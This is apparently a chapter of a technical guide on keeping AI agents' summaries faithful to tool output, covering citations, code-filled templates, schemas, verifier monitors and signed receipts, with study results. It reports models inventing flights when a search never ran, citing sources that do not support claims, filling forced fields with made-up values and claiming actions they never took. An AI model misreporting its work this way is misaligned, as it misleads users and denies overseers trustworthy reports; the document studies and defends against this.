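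## Quotations and citations that point back to tool results

A reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the model followed its grounding rules. Developers can make the answer easier to check by having the model copy out exact quotations from the tool results first and write only from those, or cite the result behind each claim. A program can then catch some errors, but it can't confirm by matching text that the evidence supports the claim.

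### Quoting before writing

Anthropic recommends extracting quotations first for tasks with documents longer than about 20,000 tokens. In its sample prompt, Claude reviews a privacy policy by copying out the passages most relevant to two data-protection laws, then bases its analysis only on those passages, citing each by number. If it finds nothing relevant, it writes "No relevant quotes found", so it doesn't have to invent a passage to complete the step.

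For the log search, the model would copy out the pool warning, the three timeouts and the restart before writing the summary. It could still miscopy an order number, but a program can catch this by searching the tool output for each quotation and rejecting any without an exact match. The developer can then send only the matching quotations to the model in a new call. In a single call, the whole output stays in the model's context, and the model may not follow an instruction to write only from the quotations.

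A quotation can match the tool result word for word and still mislead if the model cuts it badly. "48 matches" appears in "showing 5 of 48 matches", but on its own it suggests that the agent saw all 48. Requiring whole lines prevents that, but the model can still skip a line, and if it never quotes the restart, the summary can't mention it. Choosing quotations is a form of summarising, so it can lose the kind of caveats that Lee and colleagues found missing from summaries of company filings.

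### Building a citation

The developer first decides what unit of text the model can cite. OpenAI's guide to citation formatting compares three sizes. Citing a whole document shows only where the answer came from. Citing a line range shows the exact text but is harder for the model to get right. For most systems, OpenAI recommends a block of intermediate size, such as one paragraph of a contract. In a log, each line is a complete record, so one line per block is a sensible choice.

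The tool output formatter then puts an identifier next to each unit. Here is the log search again, with identifiers for the search as a whole and for each line:

```
search1     checkout log, 02:00:00 to 03:00:00
            filter: lines containing "pool" or "timeout"
            48 matches, first 5 shown in time order
search1.L1  02:14:07 WARN  pool at 95%
search1.L2  02:14:31 ERROR db timeout order=1181
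search1.L3  02:14:33 ERROR db timeout order=1182
search1.L4  02:15:02 ERROR db timeout order=1184
search1.L5  02:16:40 INFO  pool restarted
```

OpenAI wants a source to keep the same identifier across runs, but the identifiers it recommends, such as "turn2file0", combine the number of the tool call with the number of the item. The same source could therefore get a different identifier if the agent made its calls in another order. This does no harm while the conversation is open, but if people will read the incident summary next week, the runtime needs to save the result under a permanent identifier.

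Developers specify the citation format in the prompt. OpenAI's format puts the word "cite" and the identifier between special characters that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. OpenAI advises developers to keep this format because its models were trained on similar markers, and warns that unfamiliar formats cause more errors, especially on complex tasks or at low reasoning effort. It also advises letting software determine the exact position on the screen, such as a highlighted range of lines, where possible. In its sample prompt, OpenAI forbids invented identifiers and line ranges and tells the model to cite only sources that directly support the text.

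Finally, a program finds the markers in the answer, looks up each identifier and replaces the marker with a link or the original text. The program can reject an identifier that the tool never returned, but it can't check whether the model picked the right one.

### What the software can guarantee

Anthropic has built much of this procedure into its API. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, or uses blocks supplied by the developer unchanged. Log lines seldom end in full stops, so developers should divide logs into blocks themselves. Claude writes its citations in an internal format, which the service converts into a location and the text found there.

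The service takes the quoted text from the source, so Claude can't garble an order number in the quotation. Claude can still garble the number in its own sentence, for example by writing "order 1128" above a quotation about order 1182, but a reader can see the mismatch.

Simon Willison, a software developer, connects Anthropic's feature with a pattern Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, in which the system copies quotations across without letting the model alter them. Willison calls the pattern a great idea that takes complex code to build, and writes that Anthropic's feature handles the difficult parts.

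An older version of Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that every citation contains a valid pointer to the supplied documents. Anthropic's sample code also comes with an assurance that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations the developer didn't provide. The current documentation describes the same mechanism without the guarantee. Checking the pointers takes only a few lines of code, so a developer may as well do it.

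Tools can also return results that Claude can cite. According to Anthropic's *Search results*, Claude always cites a whole block. In Anthropic's example, the quotation cited for a sentence about authentication keys also includes text about rate limits, because both are in the same block. If a formatter put all five log lines in one block, Claude would cite all five for every claim in the summary.

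If a header such as "48 matches, first 5 shown" is in a document's title or context field, Claude can read it but can't cite it. With search results, the interface rejects a tool result that mixes result blocks with ordinary text, so the header has to be a block inside one of the results, where Claude can cite it like any other block.

When a search finds nothing, Anthropic recommends returning a plain message such as "No results found." This gives the reader an explanation, but Claude can't cite the message because it isn't a search result. A developer who wants a citation could instead return a search result with a single block that gives the query, the period searched and a total of zero, since the format only requires some text.

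The service also doesn't force Claude to cite everything. If the prompt restricts the output to JSON, the answer may contain few citations or none. For extracting fields with sources, Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field and checking in code that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. This check is harder in free text, because a program can find sentences without citations but can't easily tell which of them make factual claims.

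### A real line under a false claim

A citation has to pass three checks: the identifier exists, the quotation matches the source text, and the passage supports the claim. Code can do the first two checks, but the third depends on what the words mean, so a person or a support-checking model has to judge it.

The original log summary could pass both of the code's checks on every line:

| Claim | Citation | Identifier exists | Text matches | Passage supports claim |
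|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1181 timed out at 02:14:31 | search1.L2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three orders failed | search1.L2 to L4 | Yes | Yes | No, they show three timeouts among five of 48 lines |
| The full pool caused the timeouts | search1.L1 | Yes | Yes | No, the pool was at 95% and the line gives no cause |
| There were no payment errors | search1 | Yes | Yes | No, the search was for other words |
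| An engineer restarted the pool | search1.L5 | Yes | Yes | No, the line names nobody |

The causal claim is probably the most dangerous of these, because someone who follows the link finds a real warning about the pool, seconds before the timeouts, and may take it as confirmation. A more careful claim, that the first timeout came 24 seconds after the warning that the pool was at 95 per cent, should cite both L1 and L2, because the interval comes from comparing their times. A checker that tests each line separately would wrongly reject even this claim.

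Checking that a cited identifier exists does not confirm that the citation is correct, because the identifier can still lead to the wrong page, as in the archive that Jeffries studied. Identifiers that include their type, such as "search1.L2", make this error less likely.

### Citing the search instead of the lines

Citation works best when one passage contains the whole claim. Lines L2 to L4 show that at least three requests timed out, but no set of lines can show that no others did. Citing many lines is also impractical. If 33 requests timed out in that hour, a summary could list 33 line identifiers, but few readers would notice if one were missing or pointed to a restart instead of a timeout.

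A better approach is to have the tool count and then cite the search. Suppose the agent runs two more:

```
search2     checkout log, 02:00:00 to 03:00:00, all lines searched
            filter: lines containing "db timeout"
            33 matches, none shown
search3     checkout log, 02:00:00 to 03:00:00, all lines searched
            filter: lines containing "payment error"
            0 matches
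```

The summary can now cite search2 for the claim that the log records 33 database timeouts in that hour, but not for a claim that 33 orders failed. It can cite search3 for the claim that a search of the checkout log for "payment error" found nothing. The citation shows the exact search term and the period searched, so a reader who knows that the payment service writes "card declined" in its own log can see why the search missed it.

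Chethan's factory agent could have used such a citation. Code would have accepted it, but an engineer reading the query might have noticed that it named the wrong station.

The same method works for claims about patterns across many lines. To support "most of the timeouts came before the restart", the tool can count the timeouts before and after the restart at 02:16:40, and the summary can cite both totals. The runtime, not the model, has to fill in the query, period and total in each citation.

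### How often citations support the claims

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models cite sources that don't exist or don't support the models' claims. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

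A judging program extracts claims that come with a reference. For each claim, it searches the web in up to five rounds, downloads pages and PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A judge model then checks whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

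To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and up to five claims per answer. These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search:

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
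| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |

The paper's headline averages also include programming, where the judge looks for invented packages and functions in the whole answer instead of checking citations. Search lowered these averages from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent for Opus and from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues also give separate rates of bad references for the research questions. Subtracting those from the totals leaves the claims that cite a sound reference that doesn't support them:

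| Model, research questions | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. For GPT-5.2, however, it hardly changed the share of claims that had a valid reference but weren't supported by it. Checking that identifiers are valid can't catch this kind of error. Opus did much better on this measure, perhaps because it cited encyclopaedic sources more often. GPT more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, so it may have been citing papers it had read only in part.

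The rates depend on a good but imperfect judge. On just over 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0 per cent of references but only 87.9 per cent of decisions about support, where the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. Both models are about a year old, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

Log lines should be easier to cite correctly than research papers, because the model has the lines in its context. When models cited papers, between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, probably because the model could see its earlier answers. Agents have the same problem. Checking citations before an answer enters the conversation history would keep incorrect identifiers from spreading this way.

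Measurements from developers are less informative. Anthropic (2025) reported at launch that its citation feature improved recall by up to 15 per cent over most custom systems in internal tests. Recall normally means the share of needed citations that a system supplies, so it doesn't measure whether those citations support the claims. Anthropic also quotes Endex, a financial software company, which reported that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10 per cent to zero. A system that returns only valid pointers should produce that result even if some of the passages it cites don't support the claims.

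Endex also got 20 per cent more references per answer, but more references don't make an answer more accurate. When Fan and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on legal questions, the model cited 1,073 different references instead of 734, but its hallucination rate fell only from 46.2 to 44.8 per cent.

### Whether citing reduces invention

A model that has to cite a source might drop a claim when it can't find one, or it might keep the claim and cite the nearest plausible line, as with the engineer and "pool restarted". Fan and colleagues' results can't show which is more common, because every question included the citation instruction. Their judge also ignored claims without a reference, so a model could lower its measured rate by leaving invented claims uncited.

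The order of evidence and claim may matter. In OpenAI's format, the model writes the citation after the claim. Quoting first puts the evidence in front of the model before it writes the claim. Sethi and colleagues had good results with a status line before the answer, while Rocchia's record, which came after the answer, usually repeated the answer's omissions. These experiments didn't involve citations, but they suggest that quoting first is more likely to prevent invented claims, while citing afterwards mainly makes them easier to find.

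A developer could test this by giving one model the same saved logs with three different prompts: one that doesn't ask for evidence, one that asks for a citation after each claim, and one that asks for quotations before the summary. A program would remove the quotations and citation markers before grading so graders couldn't tell which prompt produced which summary. The graders would need to count supported claims as well as invented ones, because a model can avoid bad citations by writing less. To find out whether citations help readers, the developer could plant the same false claims in summaries with and without links and compare how many people find in five minutes.

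## Designs that limit how much of the data the model rewrites

Quotations and citations make a wrong number easier to find, but the model still writes every number in the summary. A developer can rule out some errors, such as the model changing order number 1182 to 1128, by having ordinary code write the parts that come straight from the tool.

### Sending the data straight to the screen

Hoang read the documentation of six agent frameworks in July 2026 and found none that sent tool data directly to the user's screen by default.

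Hoang's travel agent does this with Server-Sent Events, a standard way for a server to stream messages to a browser. Each message has a type, so the application can show flights as a table and the model's words as text. In the test of 50 flight queries, where rewriting had corrupted more than a tenth of the fields, Hoang reports complete fidelity for this design, with 3.8 times lower latency than a Markdown table. The fidelity follows from the design, because code copies the rows without passing them through the model.

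Follow-up questions need one more step. The runtime saves the rows outside the model's context and tells the model only how many there are and what the search was. When the traveller asks for "only afternoon departures", the model writes the filter settings, and code applies them to the saved rows. Hoang compared this with a version of the agent that rewrote the rows in every answer, using 24 conversations with three runs each:

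| Model | Correct answers, model rewrites rows | Correct answers, code filters and delivers rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4% | 67.0% |

Paying for a better model is a poor substitute for direct delivery. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the rows was right less often than Flash with direct delivery, and it cost about 12 times as much per answer. Direct delivery also cut Flash's average response time from 31.7 to 4.9 seconds.

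Saved rows also stop one error from causing the next. The rewriting version of Flash answered wrongly 71.9 per cent of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 31.4 per cent after a correct one. Some of those repeated errors occurred because the model was filtering its own faulty table.

Hoang changed both how the rows were stored and how they were delivered, so the gap reflects the combined effect of both changes. The agent's own filtering code also produced the answer key, so a bug in that code would have counted only against the rewriting version. Hoang reduced this risk by working out the expected number of rows by hand.

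These scores cover only the table, not the sentences around it. In the log search, the screen could show all five lines correctly beneath the comment "An engineer restarted the pool after three orders failed". The accurate table might even make the comment more believable. Direct delivery also works only for data that someone is willing to read, which might include 50 flights but not 48,000 log lines.

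### Placeholders that code fills

When the reader needs prose, the model can write a template, and code can insert the values. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, gave models data with named fields and had them write a field's name in double braces wherever its value belonged. For the log search, the model would write:

```
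The connection pool was at {{ L1.pool }} at {{ L1.time }}.
Order {{ L2.order }} timed out at {{ L2.time }}.
The pool restarted at {{ L5.time }}.
```

Code looks up each field in the tool record and produces:

```
The connection pool was at 95% at 02:14:07.
Order 1181 timed out at 02:14:31.
The pool restarted at 02:16:40.
```

Every inserted value is an exact copy, and the application can link it to its source. In 20 basketball reports, more than 99 per cent of the placeholders that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote referred to the right field. Links added afterwards, by searching the finished text for matching values, were right less than half the time, because a number like 30 can match several statistics. In a separate test, the links made from placeholders cut the average time people needed to check a text by 20 per cent.

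A model can also name a field that doesn't exist. In the tests of biographies and basketball reports, up to 4 per cent of responses had at least one placeholder that the code couldn't fill, so it inserted "undefined" instead. This looks bad, but a reader is less likely to act on it than on a plausible wrong number.

A fixed template can produce grammatical errors such as "1 timeouts". The problem is worse in languages where names and titles change form. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) prompts a model to write German hospital letters without real names, dates or numbers. Each placeholder for a person specifies the form of the name and its grammatical case, so code can insert the right version.

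The design doesn't control the words between the placeholders. "An engineer restarted the pool at {{ L5.time }}" would pass whether or not the log mentions an engineer. A number the model typed itself would also pass, unless code rejects templates with digits outside the braces. The model can also combine fields from different lines. "Order {{ L4.order }} timed out at {{ L3.time }}" gives order 1184 the time that belongs to order 1182. A single placeholder for the whole event would prevent this.

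In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to whole claims. They compared free writing with two designs for statistical reports. In a hybrid template, the model chose the values for fixed slots. In claim-locked reporting, code first set which claims could appear, along with each claim's numbers, direction and permitted strength. The model then wrote only the text connecting the claims.

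| Method | Numbers shared between repeated reports on brain scans | Clinical-trial reports that reversed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0% |

The template made the reports more consistent but didn't stop the model from describing an increase as a decrease. Consistent reports aren't necessarily accurate, since they can repeat the same error every time. Claim-locked reporting had no direction errors, but this result is less impressive than it looks because code took the direction from labels already in the data.

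An example from Fan and colleagues shows how a correct number can mislead. An analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between obese people and people of normal weight, but only eight remained after adjusting for body mass index. A template could insert 10,041 correctly and leave out the adjustment. Fan and colleagues store both figures in one claim, which the model can't split.

For the log, a placeholder for the count could likewise expand to "three timeouts in the five lines shown", so the model can't omit that the count covers only those lines. But the developer has to anticipate each claim, which is easier for a nightly report than for an open question about what went wrong.

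### Calculating in code

A placeholder can only insert a value that exists in the record. For a count, sum or ranking, the tool or the runtime should calculate the value first. If the checkout log is in a database, one query can count all the timeouts and divide them at the restart:

```
SELECT count(*)                                    AS total,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE time <  '02:16:40')  AS before_restart,
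       count(*) FILTER (WHERE time >= '02:16:40')  AS after_restart
FROM   checkout_log
WHERE  time BETWEEN '02:00:00' AND '03:00:00'
  AND  message LIKE '%db timeout%'
```

The query returns 33, 3 and 30. The model's template and the filled text are:

```
The log records {{ total }} database timeouts in the hour:
{{ before_restart }} before the restart at {{ L5.time }} and
{{ after_restart }} after it.
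```

The log records 33 database timeouts in the hour:
3 before the restart at 02:16:40 and
30 after it.
```

The 30 later timeouts show that the restart didn't end the incident.

Code guarantees the arithmetic, but the model may still specify the wrong calculation. Of the 26 wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave with Hoang's direct delivery, 22 came from wrong filter settings. Flash's settings differed from the expected ones in 27.2 per cent of answers, but in about three-quarters of those answers they still selected exactly the right rows.

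The code around a calculation can fail too. Hoang's framework silently dropped a date setting that the filter didn't accept, so a traveller who asked for a week of flights got only one day. Displaying the filter the code applied, rather than the one the model requested, would have made the error visible.

Some agent systems let the model write such calculations as it works. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model's code operates on data held in the program's memory, so the full result doesn't have to enter the model's context as text. Other systems save long results to a file and let the model read parts of it.

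Keeping data out of the context can make answers less accurate if the model then has to find the result again. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on 158 questions about a chemistry simulator whose reports ran to more than 800,000 characters. Agents that read a saved report through an outline computed the right value about as often as agents with the output in their context, but gave it as their answer less often. In one run, the value appeared in two files, and the agent's answer depended on which file it read. A calculation should therefore return its result under a clear name, like "total" in the query above, so that the model doesn't have to look for it.

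### Schemas and nullable fields

Developers often supply a schema for the model's answer, as they do for a tool's inputs, so that the answer comes in named fields that other software can use. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees a match through constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing any token that would break the schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* makes a similar guarantee, except when the model refuses for safety reasons or the response gets cut off.

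A schema can require an order number to be an integer, but it will accept 1128 even when the correct number is 1182. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from supplied material. Nearly all the answers matched their schemas, but the best model got only 83.0 per cent of values right on written text. The scoring was strict ("United States" was marked wrong where the answer key had "American"), so some of the remaining 17 per cent were harmless differences.

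A required field can also make a model invent a value. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social media posts that showed how many replies each post had but none of their text, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form whose fields accepted null or "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a value everywhere. These are the rates of invented reactions for five of the models:

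| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 reported the missing evidence whenever the format allowed it, but adding a nullable field did little for Sonnet or Llama. A nullable field therefore allows an honest answer without ensuring one. Haiku's zero means that it refused to fill in the strict form all 40 times, which is honest but would crash a program expecting a form.

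Fields with a fixed list of choices are the most dangerous. In another of Usman's tests, a support ticket recorded a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. For the log, a form might ask who restarted the pool:

```
"restarted_by": { "type": "string",
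                  "enum": ["engineer", "health check"] }
```

The model has to pick one, although the log names neither. Adding "not recorded" to the list fixes the form.

OpenAI requires every field to be present, so a developer makes a field optional by allowing null as a type. In OpenAI's example, a temperature unit may be a string or null, but the list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". Under JSON Schema rules, that list would exclude null, so adding null to it is safer.

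OpenAI's models also fill in fields in the order the schema lists them, so a developer can put a status field before the values, as in the prompt from Sethi and colleagues that worked best.

### Separating empty, partial and failed results

A null in a report could mean that the log doesn't record something, that nobody searched for it or that the search crashed. The runtime often has the information to tell these cases apart, but *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that in the usual agent loop a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation. Software that tries to recognise failures from that text can miss some or raise false alarms.

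The runtime can instead attach a state to every result, based on what happened when the tool ran, and let the state decide what happens next:

| State | When code sets it | What code does |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The search covered the whole period and returned every match | Asks the model for a summary |
| Empty | The search finished and matched nothing | Prints the query, the period and "0 matches" |
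| Partial | The tool returned fewer lines than matched, or stopped early | Fetches the rest, or asks for a summary and prints the limit above it |
| Failed | The tool returned an error, or data that code can't read | Retries, then prints that the search failed |
| Not run | The record contains no such search | Runs it, or prints that nobody searched |

If the log server is down, code writes "The search of the checkout log failed" instead of having the model summarise that search, so the model can't misreport the failure as a night without problems. When one of three searches fails, the model can summarise the other two, and code adds the line about the third.

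The last state matters because a model can skip a search without anyone noticing. In one of Hoang's early runs, the search for flights from London to Rome never started. The rewriting version invented two flights with believable numbers and prices, then filtered and sorted them for the rest of the conversation. Its prompt at the time included examples that encouraged this, but even after Hoang fixed the prompt, the model sometimes invented a row or two when no data had arrived. The version with direct delivery showed an empty table, which is much better, but a traveller could still think there were no flights. A "not run" state would show that the search hadn't happened.

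These states are only as reliable as the code that sets them. Tools can mark unusable data as "ok", as in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, so the code has to check the value as well as the status. If a service returns half its rows without a total row count, the code will mark the result as complete, and the summary will be wrong in the way Kaynar and colleagues observed.

### Favouring words from the source

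The model can also write the whole summary while software adjusts its choice of words. Before each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, add a bonus to tokens that appear in the source:

new score(w) = old score(w) + Δ(w) if w appears in the source

new score(w) = old score(w) otherwise

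In the simplest version, the bonus Δ is a constant. If a token from the source and one from elsewhere each had a 50 per cent chance, a bonus of 1 would raise the source token's chance to about 73 per cent.

The second version varies the bonus with how much the source affects the model's prediction:

Δ = δmin + (δmax − δmin) × D

Here δmin and δmax are the smallest and largest bonuses allowed. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the source, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The third version also multiplies each token's bonus by an estimate of the token's relevance at that point in the text.

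The table compares the best of the three versions with the best of three earlier decoding methods, all using Llama 3 8B. The summary scores come from an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the other two rows give accuracy.

| Task | Context-Fidelity Boosting | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news, CNN/DM | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| Summaries of news, XSum | 66.9 | 51.9 |
| Questions where the source agrees with the model's memory | 73.4% | 66.8% |
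| Questions where the source contradicts it | 34.9% | 86.5% |

The main results don't include ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much the method improves on it. The last row is the most relevant to tool output, because a share price that differs from the one the model remembers is this kind of conflict. ADACAD, the earlier method that did best on that row, suppresses what the model would have written without the source.

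A bonus for source words also doesn't account for which of them belong together. Orders 1181, 1182 and 1184 all appear in the log, so the simplest version favours all three even when only one is right. It helps that "engineer" gets no bonus, since it isn't in the log, but "unknown" and "possibly" get none either, and an accurate summary of this log needs them.

Zhang and colleagues' method requires the model's logits, and its third version also uses the model's internal attention values. Developers who run an open model can get these, but those who use a commercial model through its interface generally can't.

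## Checking a summary against the tool record before it is shown

The runtime has a record of every tool call and its output, so it can check the model's summary against that record before showing it to the user. Ordinary code can look up the summary's values in the record, signed receipts can show which calls took place, and a second model can judge whether the output supports each claim.

### Looking up values in code

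*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program for testing agents before release that uses simple rules to compare an agent's answer with the tool output. The program extracts identifiers such as SKU-42, quotations, and whole numbers with at least two digits from the answer, and fails the answer if any of them is missing from the tool output. It also fails an answer that contains a phrase such as "closed the ticket" if the agent called no tool with a name like "close" or "update".

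Checking a summary against the tool record works well for values that have only one correct form. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which covers AI agents in the Earth sciences, describes an agent that cited 21 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of research papers, in a literature review. Seven of them had never appeared in its search results. The system now compares every DOI with the sources the agent retrieved.

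In the log search, Gupta's rules would flag order 1128, because that number isn't in the output. They would miss "order 118", which matches the first three digits of 1181. They would also miss "order 1181 timed out at 02:14:33", because both values appear in the log, though on different lines. A stricter program would compare whole fields within a single line.

Strict matching can also reject correct answers. The 24-second gap between the pool warning and the first visible timeout is correct, but "24" appears nowhere in the log. Gurram's answer check therefore also accepts averages, minimums, maximums, ranges and unit conversions. However, each extra permitted value gives a wrong number another chance to match.

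Gupta's full set of tests, which also checks the choice and order of tool calls, classified all 55 cases correctly. But Gupta wrote both the cases and the rules, and only ten cases had a fault in the answer itself.

### The Monitor in the broken-tool tasks

Kaynar and colleagues added a verifier called the Monitor to their experiments with broken tools. It combines checks in code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. In outline, it works like this:

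```
After a tool error, at each later step:
    the second model reads the record and may send the agent advice
    (at most five times per run)

When the agent submits an answer:
    if the task asks for a sum, count or average:
        recompute it from the rows the agent retrieved
        object if the result differs
    if the answer states no checkable value:
        ask the agent to restate it, then check again
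    if none of the main values appears in any tool output,
    and recomputing didn't produce them:
        object
    otherwise:
        the second model checks that the answer fits the question

After an objection, the agent may revise and resubmit once.
```

The recomputation comes before the search for values because a correct total may not appear in any row.

In an early version, the second model judged whether the final answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model could not reliably distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the final check into code and left the model to judge only relevance.

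They then repeated the 2,100 faulted runs with the full Monitor, and again with a code-only version that left out the relevance check:

| Outcome | No Monitor | Code-only version | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The full Monitor reduced fabrication for all four agents. The two Llama models improved most in correct answers, from 19 to 39 per cent and from 33 to 55. Some of that improvement probably came from the stronger model's advice during the task, but Kaynar and colleagues didn't test the advice on its own, so its effect can't be separated from that of the final check. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. One cause of lost answers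 was the recomputation step, which sometimes misread which total the task required and rejected a correct one.

The Monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, in which the agents took about 11 steps. Most of those calls were for supervision during the task, since the final check needs at most one. The same researchers' honesty clause needed no extra calls and cut fabrication about as much as the code-only version did, but it didn't increase the share of correct answers.

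The Monitor misses partial data for two reasons. It starts only after an error, and a truncated result doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted. Even when it acts, it has only the rows the agent received. In the revenue example, recomputing the total from half the table gives the same wrong $32,000.

The verifier needs to query the database again to catch that error. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) prompts its reviewer to recompute the expected answer independently and warns it against repeating the agent's mistake. For the revenue question, the reviewer could run its own sum over the full table.

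### Signed receipts

Searching for values doesn't show whether the agent made the calls it describes. Basu's system, NabaOS, checks this with receipts that the runtime creates:

```
For each tool call, the runtime:
    runs the tool
    records an id, the tool's name, the time, the number of results,
    selected facts, and hashes of the input and output
    signs the receipt with a secret key
    gives the model the output and the receipt's id

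The model writes its answer and tags each claim
with a kind of evidence and a receipt id.

For each claim, code checks the receipt:
    direct report    the signature is valid; counts and facts match
    inference        the premises are among the recorded facts
    absence          the number of results is zero
    outside source   the agent fetched that source
    no evidence      flag the claim
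```

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different one. The signature combines several fields with the secret key:

signature = HMAC(key, id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can reproduce without the key. The model never has the key, so it can't create a valid receipt for a search that didn't happen. Basu writes that the signature also protects the number of results, but that field is missing from the printed formula. A developer should add the count and the selected facts to the signed fields, or recompute both from output that matches the hash.

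Basu tested the system by planting errors in correct answers from simulated scenarios, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The test used 1,200 scenarios with errors, 200 of each kind, and 600 without.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct finding | 82.3% |
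| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system also flagged 4 per cent of the clean answers. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 per cent, but the rates for the six kinds of error average 87 per cent, and the two figures should match because the kinds were equally common. The figures are therefore best taken as approximate. They are also weak evidence of how often the system would catch a model's natural errors, which may be subtler than a changed number.

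Some checks depend on the model tagging its own claims. Models supplied the tags in 85 to 92 per cent of responses, and the system treats an untagged response as having no evidence. A guess that the model tags as tool output can also pass the inference check.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested receipts on live agent runs instead of edited answers. The system checks only claims that the agent completed an action, such as sending a message or saving a file. A small language model picks out those claims, and code looks for a receipt showing that a matching call succeeded. In 60 runs, the system caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound replies. Seven of these false alarms were honest reports of the form "attempted X, but failed". The system split them at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success. If it blocked these replies, users would lose the honest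 failure reports that grounding rules are supposed to encourage.

A signature proves that a call happened and that nobody has since altered its record, but not that the summary is right. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two properties separately. Its receipts link each claim to an exact passage and to the run that produced it. The program rejected all 144 records that the researchers had tampered with. It also had a simple test of support, which accepted a claim if at least half of the claim's distinct words appeared in the cited passage. All 16 claims written to fool that test passed, each with a valid receipt.

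In many systems, comparing the answer with an unsigned log would catch the same false claims. The signature matters when someone could edit the log, such as an agent with access to the machine that stores it.

### Judging whether the output supports a claim

Neither values nor receipts can settle whether "pool restarted" supports "an engineer restarted the pool". For that, the runtime needs a model that judges entailment, meaning whether one text supports another. The usual procedure is short:

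```
Split the summary into claims that make sense on their own.
For each claim:
    ask a model whether the tool output supports it
Accept the summary only if the output supports every claim.
```

"An engineer restarted the full pool at 02:16:40" contains three claims: the pool restarted at 02:16:40, an engineer restarted it, and the restart covered the full pool. The log supports only the first. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses the same rule as the last line of the procedure, which rejects the whole statement if any part is unsupported.

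Splitting a summary into claims can introduce errors. "Three of the five entries shown are timeouts" might become "there were three timeouts", which no longer limits the count to the entries shown. Such changes seem to be rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had split from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense.

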